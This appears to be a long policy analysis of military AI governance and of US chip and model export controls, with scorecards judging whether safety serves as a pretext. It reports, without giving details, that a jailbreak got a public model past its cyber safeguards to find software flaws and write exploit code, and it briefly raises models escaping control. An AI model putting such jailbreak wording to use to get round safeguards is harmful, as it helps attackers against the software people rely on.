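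| Declarations from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | 45 states for the 2026 text, without the United States or China | No | Nobody; states may share information |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | All UN members can vote | No | Nobody; the Secretary-General may report |
| Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 128 states | Undecided until 2028 | Undecided; under the existing convention, states report on themselves |

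States that endorse the American-led declaration say they will check that new weapons are lawful, test them, train the people who use them, and make sure they can switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. Much of this was already Pentagon policy, so the United States gave up little by proposing it. The first version also committed states to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 did not.

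The REAIM summits have lost support as their texts have become more specific. China and the United States both endorsed the first text, in The Hague in 2023, and the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed that day. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 later that month, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine.

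The 20 principles at A Coruña were undemanding. Under one, states would share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", which lets each state decide what to withhold. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were still uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also attributed the reluctance to tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose country signed, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to keep them.

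The UN votes have a similar pattern. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, but not China. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against the resolution doesn't mean that a state wants AI to launch missiles. The opponents may have disliked the wording or having other states set the terms.

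A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed by 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia again opposed. It mostly set up informal discussions in Geneva. China was not among the five states that opposed it or the five that abstained, so it must have voted in favour or missed the vote. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats the UN discussions as a new forum for developing norms. Supporting a discussion would not have required the United States to give up any weapons, so military necessity does not explain its vote well. A general dislike of UN rule-making might explain it better.

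### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The CCW talks are the most likely of the four to produce binding rules. The convention already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted the members to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations.

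The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At the review conference in Geneva, nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russian objections to the procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. On 21 November, delegates reached a compromise that gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

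*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well members apply the existing convention, which suggests that checking compliance with a new one may be difficult too.

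China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal weapons that act without any human intervention, that nobody can stop once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that can learn beyond what their makers expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. If the ban applies only to weapons with all of these features, China would give up very little, and a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would remain legal.

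The 163 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object. Opponents of landmines did this in 1997 and got a ban that most of the world joined, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably also stay out of a treaty on them. Compliance would be harder to check than with landmines, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks.

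### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI with each other. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, in Washington, they agreed to add a communication channel to help calm serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House did not specify a start date, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

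A channel like this could prevent a war, for example if an AI agent attacked a power grid and the country it came from could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But it does not limit what either army builds. After the summit, CBS News quoted Trump on how far he would go: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his wording varied. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military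 operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Armies make thousands of decisions a day with the help of software, from routing fuel trucks to picking targets out of satellite images. Requiring human involvement in each one would change how both armies work. A rule that applied only to launching major operations would change almost nothing, since presidents and generals already decide when to launch them. It would still allow a general to order an attack and then leave a thousand drones to select whom to kill.

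China's record of the meeting doesn't settle which version is right. In the Xinhua account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This proposal is about AI in general, and his reported remarks on AI don't mention military decisions. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that he had said much the same at the White House in September, so the remarks aren't evidence of a new agreement.

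There is no American text to compare either. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting, and VOA reported the following week that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Nobody has publicly defined a "major" operation or said what a human must do to be "involved". By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

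Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. Ten days earlier he had said he expected the two sides to exchange ideas on testing models and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's defence ministry had publicly supported human control of weapons in March. An unwritten understanding can matter if both leaders pass it on to their generals. But outsiders can't check whether they have, and either leader would face little consequence for ignoring it.

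### What the armed forces are doing

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had refused to accept a limit of this kind from a supplier. In the dispute that led to Anthropic's blacklisting, the department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, without exceptions for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons with no human involved. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

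The officials had a point about who should decide, since few people would want a software company to have a veto over national defence. But that is an argument for Congress to set the limits, and the Pentagon could not point to a law that contained them. If the department really had no plans for fully autonomous weapons, the exception would hardly have constrained it at the time, so it seems to have been protecting its freedom to change its plans.

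In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. A four-star officer will lead it, with powers similar to those of a military service. It is expected to start work late in 2027, according to Trevithick's *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (2026). An interim effort, Project Agincourt, will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop systems quickly and shift decisions and money closer to front-line units. They will test the systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Hegseth complained that weapons buying is too slow.

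None of this breaks the understanding Bessent described, at least in its narrow form. Still, the plan gives the command a strong reason to move fast, and the announcement had much more about speed than safeguards.

China has similar ambitions. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent warfare", meaning war that depends on AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study for Georgetown's CSET, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in the 2020 purchasing records of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The current figure is probably higher. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed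 up its decisions so it can act before its enemies do.

Liao also explained why human involvement may mean little in practice. Without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure may simply accept what the machine recommends. An officer with ten seconds to approve each of a hundred targets probably isn't making the decision, despite being involved in it. An army that adopts AI to act faster than its enemy will be reluctant to give that officer more time.

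Chinese officials have focused on the American programmes. In March the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted access to companies' AI. He said China opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" and warned of a future like *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He announced no limits on the PLA's own programmes. Outsiders know less about those programmes than about American ones, partly because Chinese companies and legislators don't argue with their defence ministry in public, so the shorter public record doesn't mean that the PLA is doing less.

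### Do armies need separate rules?

Governments have sensible reasons to treat armies differently. If the Pentagon published the conditions under which its target-recognition software fails, an enemy could recreate them. A country that unilaterally gave up a useful weapon might also tempt its rival to attack. And many states would refuse to join an AI treaty that covered their armed forces, so insisting on military coverage could mean losing the civilian rules as well.

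The need for secrecy is a reason not to publish test results, but an army can still let people with security clearances check its systems. The United States does something like this with nuclear weapons. Since 1988, an independent board with access to classified information has advised on safety at the plants and laboratories that make the weapons. A similar board for military AI would protect Americans from careless engineering, though it would do little to reassure China.

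Deterrence is a good argument against giving up a weapon unilaterally. It is a much weaker argument against offering to give it up if the rival does too, and weaker still against signing a non-binding text such as the one at A Coruña. A defender of not signing could say that democracies have to take even non-binding promises seriously, because their courts, voters and allies will hold them to their word, while an authoritarian rival can sign a promise and ignore it. That may be true, but it doesn't describe what happened at A Coruña, where China didn't sign either.

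How much danger an exemption leaves depends on the hazard. If governments are worried about criminals using a public chatbot to design a virus, exempting the army matters little, because armies don't offer chatbots to the public. If they are worried about losing control of a very capable model, the exemption could defeat the purpose of the rule, since a model could escape from a military laboratory as easily as from a company. The EU drafters' preference for international law doesn't help much here. The laws of war require armies to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm when they attack, but they hardly cover accidents during training.

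As far as outsiders know, companies rather than armies now train the most capable models, so rules for companies cover most of the danger of losing control of AI, even with a military exemption. That would change if governments moved the largest training runs into classified facilities, and a strict cap on civilian training would give them a reason to do so. The most powerful models would then be trained where there is the least outside scrutiny. Treaty proposals that cover only civilian AI have the same weakness.

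The exemption does more to preserve a military lead, as in the invented example of States A and B. Even if companies keep training all the best models, none of the rules described here would stop the state with more chips and better suppliers from putting more AI into its weapons.

Exemptions like these are nevertheless poor evidence of a pretext, because almost every government, sincere or not, would want one. Luxembourg, which has no military lead in AI to protect, accepted the one in the AI Act. A government's refusal of limits that would require it to give up almost nothing is somewhat more revealing. The American votes at the UN and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggest that the US government wants to keep its military options open. China's record looks better on paper, but China has mostly supported principles with which nobody can check compliance and a ban that would probably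 not cover the weapons it is building.

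## How do American controls on chips and models fare?

The US government has said openly that it restricts chip sales to hold back China's armed forces. These controls may entrench a military lead, but they aren't a safety pretext, because nobody justified them by AI safety. The charge of pretext makes sense only where officials cite dangers from AI itself. They did so for part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and again in June 2026, when the government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models for fear that users could get past the safeguards.

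### Chips and "as large of a lead as possible"

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales to China. The rule covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

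The department said at the time that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. It tightened the rule a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said both versions were meant to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

Judged as a safety measure, the October 2022 rule would do badly on the seven signs. It puts no limit on American computing, singles out a rival, and doesn't say what China could do to have it lifted. But a rule against a military rival would look like this even if its stated purpose were honest. The military reason could itself be a pretext, for instance for protecting American companies from competition, but that seems unlikely because the rule cost American chipmakers sales in one of their largest markets. China has a stronger complaint about the rule's effect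 than about its motive, because the rule also keeps chips from Chinese hospitals and universities.

Trump's government has kept Sullivan's aim, at least in words. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and after the September 2026 summit Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason not to slow down. A government that states this goal openly has little need to hide it behind safety, but outsiders are less likely to believe such a government when it cites safety for a measure that also widens the lead.

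### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Every other country, even NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, was limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with exceptions for small orders and for data centres that met American security standards.

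The rule also covered *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Companies would have needed permission to send the weights of the most advanced models to many countries if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule's stated concern was that such models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and strengthen rival armies.

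The stated reasons were already mixed. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the rule would protect against "the national security risks associated with AI" and keep the technology from adversaries, as quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research organisation RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that most of the world's large AI systems were in the United States, and that the administration was also asking how to keep that leadership at home. The rule supports his reading, because American companies that wanted the easiest route to building abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, which does nothing to stop a terrorist from misusing a model.

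The control on model weights fits an AI hazard better, though not perfectly. It exempted models that anyone can download, since a licence can't restrict what is already public. A company could have avoided the licence by publishing its model, which would have let any user remove the safeguards.

The Diffusion Rule did better on terms of entry than any other American chip control. A data-centre operator in the middle tier knew which security standards it had to meet, and a government could raise its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington, but China had no such route. Nvidia objected that the rules were "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for security. This was also a charge of pretext, but the alleged pretext was military rivalry rather than safety.

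The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025 Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it, saying it had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. They formally repealed it in November 2026. A new government's change of mind is weak evidence of whether the old one was sincere. But the new officials did not replace the controls on weights, and when they wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had no suitable legal category for it.

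### Selling restricted chips for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the U.S. government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. By July officials had agreed to allow the sales again, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from such sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. By the Commerce Department's measure, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

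The official text followed in January 2026. Under it, officials review applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, with limits on speed and memory that exclude Nvidia's newest products. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers, and the exporter must confirm that no barred user will get access, even remotely. The law firm Fenwick notes that the chips must ship from the United States to qualify. The government collects its share as a tariff. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25 percent charge on covered chips that enter the country on their way to customers elsewhere. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

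The customer checks address the military danger, at least in principle, but the fee doesn't address any danger. Taking a quarter of the price of H200s would not make a model trained on them any safer if a Chinese laboratory lost control of it. The fee is also small beside the military stakes. If Nvidia sold China 500,000 chips at $30,000 each, to use made-up figures, the government would receive $3.75 billion, well under 1 percent of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. That would be far too little if the chips gave the People's Liberation Army a serious advantage.

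Officials have a better argument for selling chips to China than the money. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. A Chinese industry that depends on American chips has less reason to buy from Huawei, and Washington could cut it off later. On this argument, selling the second-best chips is another way to keep a lead. It might work, but China's government recognises the risk and has been pushing its companies to buy Chinese chips.

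The sales are evidence against both the safety motive and the military one, because a government that was very afraid of Chinese AI or wanted the largest possible lead would be unlikely to sell these chips. Most likely, this administration weighs the military risk against revenue, trade talks and Nvidia's market share, and worries about that risk less than its predecessor did. It has bargained with other controls too. According to MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal*, it delayed the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 after a deal with China. The rule would extend the American trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

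### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, the department's measure of computing speed, to a company based in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. This threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

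The chip threshold is far too low to catch only frontier training. At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a dangerous model. They could still run many copies of an existing model, which might be useful to an army. A low chip threshold also makes it harder for a company to rent a little from each of many unconnected data centres. It fits the rule's stated aim of stopping companies from getting around the earlier military controls much better than it fits a fear of runaway AI.

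One exception to the rule covers software that only recommends products or posts, but not software that generates new content, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The rule fits its purpose better with this exception, since an online shop's recommendations pose no military threat.

The other exception is for American companies. Shipments to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries now need a licence because the department thinks smuggling is likely there, but companies based in the United States only have to report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). There is an innocent reason for this, since American officials can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. But a Malaysian operator with excellent security has to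 wait for a licence when an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't. Basing the exception on a security standard that any company could meet would discriminate less.

The rule also extends American control to equipment already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts renting its chips to a Chinese company on this scale, it may need a licence even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing suppliers have 90 days to get one. The department will decide case by case. For the five countries where it suspects smuggling, it will consider how well each enforces its own export controls, so their governments know roughly what to improve. Chinese companies have no comparable list, although a licence is still possible.

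The timing suggests several motives. The department announced the rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had said four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not acted. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule. Some officials probably wanted to hold back China's computing, and others to look tough before the summit or to end an embarrassing story.

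It is uncertain how much these controls entrench the American lead, partly because some companies get around them. Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow into China. If he is right, the controls have slowed Chinese companies less than the written rules suggest.

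### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

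On Friday 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. News Times (2026) reports that the order applied "until further notice" and that violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

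*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The letter gave no details of how this might happen. Anthropic understood the real worry to be a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

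Anthropic answered that this was routine defensive work. When it repeated the test, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order kept foreigners from an ability that China already had. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted its product back, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the tests.

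More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government in support of Anthropic. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, some of which resemble the seven signs. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, the members ask for the technical evidence behind the order. They also ask whether unrestricted models have the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the licence requirement lifted.

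The first relief came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. A June update by the law firm Mayer Brown describes this staged release, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the developer and the models.

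On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

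### Was nationality a sensible proxy?

A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, regardless of nationality. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the order covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States or an American criminal could therefore have kept using the models, but a British engineer protecting a hospital in London could not. A foreign spy could have got around the order by opening an account in an American's name.

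The order added little protection against users in China, whom Anthropic's terms of service already excluded. Most of the people it newly shut out must have lived in friendly or neutral countries, or in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order then treated the institute's British staff, among others, as a risk.

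Axios reported that the sudden loss of the models had caused uncertainty among allies and "stunted" their cyber capabilities. The partial return widened the gap between Americans and allies, because for four days only the American institutions on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore access for foreign partners in Project Glasswing. An ally that relies on an American model to protect its power grid now knows that Washington can suddenly cut off access, and may want a model of its own.

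By 26 June the government had partly stopped restricting access by nationality. Reddie (2026) reports that its second letter let foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations use Mythos 5. Access now depended on whether the department trusted the organisation. That is a much better proxy for the hazard than nationality, since an organisation can control who logs in and what they do. Approving a British hospital or a Japanese bank on the same basis would have been easy to justify, but the list included only American institutions.

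### The best case for the order

The government's strongest argument is that it used the only tool it had. No American law clearly lets officials recall an unsafe AI model. Export law lets them act within hours, but it governs foreigners' access. If officials knew that Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, they knew the order would take the model away from everyone, as a safety recall would. Whether Lutnick expected this is unclear.

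Even this tool may have been unlawful. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress has been considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access. The military intelligence clause in Lutnick's letter applies to a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown calls its use against every foreigner unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

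Officials also had reason to hurry. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that Anthropic itself had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards. Researchers had found a way past some of those safeguards within days of the release. The Amazon technique may have been harmless, but officials could not be sure that the next one would be. Eighteen days without a new model is a minor harm if it prevents an attack on the banking system. Mayer Brown, though critical of the legal reasoning, agrees that the public record supports the fear of foreign military intelligence getting hold of these models. Officials may also have had information they couldn't publish. There were reports of a worry that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export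 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that the reports rest on anonymous sources.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order in Congress in July. He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk and had not relied on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order before it went out, and said the law did not require them to. The government hasn't published its assessment. Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch, which makes the government's case harder to believe.

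Fear of misuse is still the most plausible main motive. A government that wanted a military advantage from the order would have kept the models running for Americans from the start and would not have restored foreigners' access after 18 days. Anthropic's fix also matched the stated worry about jailbreaks. In the legal wording, Lutnick gave a military reason for what looks mostly like a safety measure, which is the reverse of the usual suspicion about pretexts.

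Officials may also have acted partly out of a wish for power over Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year for refusing some military uses, and Bove cites a Politico report that the company had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The similar request to OpenAI suggests that retaliation was not the only motive. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

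The arrangements that followed may matter more for the military balance than the 18 days did. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its release and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get it early. Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access and to have its own staff work alongside them. Testing before release is sensible for safety, but it may also show American agencies new ways to attack computer systems weeks before allies or rivals have the model. The framework doesn't stop the agencies from using what they learn.

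### Distillation and "AI hegemonism"

The United States and China argued over Claude again in the summer of 2026, this time about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on an industrial scale to build its model Kimi K3. Bessent threatened to impose financial sanctions on companies that covertly distilled models, or to put them on the Entity List, which would cut them off from American chips and software. China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemonism" and promised to take "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed Chinese interests, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*.

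Anthropic had told American lawmakers earlier in the year that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. No outsider has audited Anthropic's count of Moonshot's share, and Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from its own engineering. The ministry argued that distillation is common, which is true but doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts. It also argued that Washington had shown no factual or legal grounds for punishment, which is fair based on the public evidence.

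Distillation can be a safety problem, because a copy can learn a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. But the threatened punishments are for copying, whether or not the copy is dangerous, so they would apply even to Chinese laboratories that added excellent safeguards of their own. The threats look more like an attempt to protect American companies' work and the national lead. Anthropic has also used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls, which would slow Chinese companies that never distilled anything. The ministry's accusation that Washington wants to hold back Chinese technology is therefore probably partly right, and American officials have been fairly open about that aim. At the time of that exchange, the American government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

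### Results on the seven signs

The table judges each measure against the danger officials cited for it, so a weak result for a military control is not evidence that safety was a pretext. The brackets show how much confidence the public evidence supports. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gets some credit for self-binding because Americans also lost access to the models, though the order's text did not require this. Every measure fails on reciprocal inspection because American rules require records from foreign data centres and their customers, but none allows China or anyone else to inspect an American data centre.

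| | October 2022 chip controls | AI Diffusion Rule | H20 and H200 sales | November 2026 data-centre rule | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Distillation threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-binding | Weak (high) | Weak (high) | Weak (medium) | Weak (high) | Partial (medium) | Weak (medium) |
| Fit to the hazard | Partial (medium) | Partial (medium) | Weak (medium) | Partial (medium) | Weak (medium) | Weak (low) |
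| Checkable evidence | Partial (low) | Partial (low) | Weak (medium) | Partial (medium) | Weak (high) | Weak (medium) |
| Least discrimination | Weak (medium) | Partial (medium) | Partial (low) | Weak (medium) | Weak (high) | Weak (low) |
| Consistency | Partial (medium) | Partial (low) | Weak (high) | Partial (medium) | Partial (medium) | Unclear |
| Terms of exit and entry | Weak (high) | Partial (high) | Partial (medium) | Partial (medium) | Weak at first, then partial (medium) | Weak (medium) |
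| Reciprocal inspection | Weak (high) | Weak (high) | Weak (high) | Weak (high) | Weak (high) | Weak (high) |
| Most likely motive | Military rivalry, openly stated (high) | Mixed (medium) | Trade and revenue (medium) | Mostly military rivalry (medium) | Mostly fear of misuse (low) | Commercial and national rivalry (medium) |
| Entrenchment of the American lead | Substantial, despite leaks (medium) | None, never enforced (high) | Narrows the lead, unless China comes to depend on the chips (low) | Possibly large (low) | Very small (medium) | None yet (high) |

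## How do China's proposals and controls fare?

While the United States has mostly tried to limit what other countries can buy, China has mostly proposed that countries share AI and govern it together. These proposals often mention safety but would require almost nothing of any government, including China's. China's closest counterpart to the American chip controls is its licensing of rare-earth exports, which it justifies on national security grounds.

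### What the official texts ask for

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is a short statement of principles, including that AI should stay under human control, governments should test systems according to their level of risk, and developing countries should have more say. On military AI, it asks countries to "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude", as quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026). The initiative doesn't define "prudent" and wouldn't require any army to stop or report anything.

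The initiative is more pointed about trade. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Xi announced it a day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, though his officials had presumably been drafting it for longer. Chinese scholars make the same complaint more plainly. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, objects to treating all AI governance as a matter of "technological containment". Xin Qiang of Fudan University says governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). This objection is about entrenching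 a lead, not about using safety as a pretext.

Premier Li Qiang presented a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. It encourages countries to build data centres, share data and open-source software, agree on technical standards and assess AI's risks. It sets no limit on compute, no deadline for tests and no penalty for skipping them. A government could endorse both documents and keep training larger models for its army.

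### The World AI Cooperation Organization

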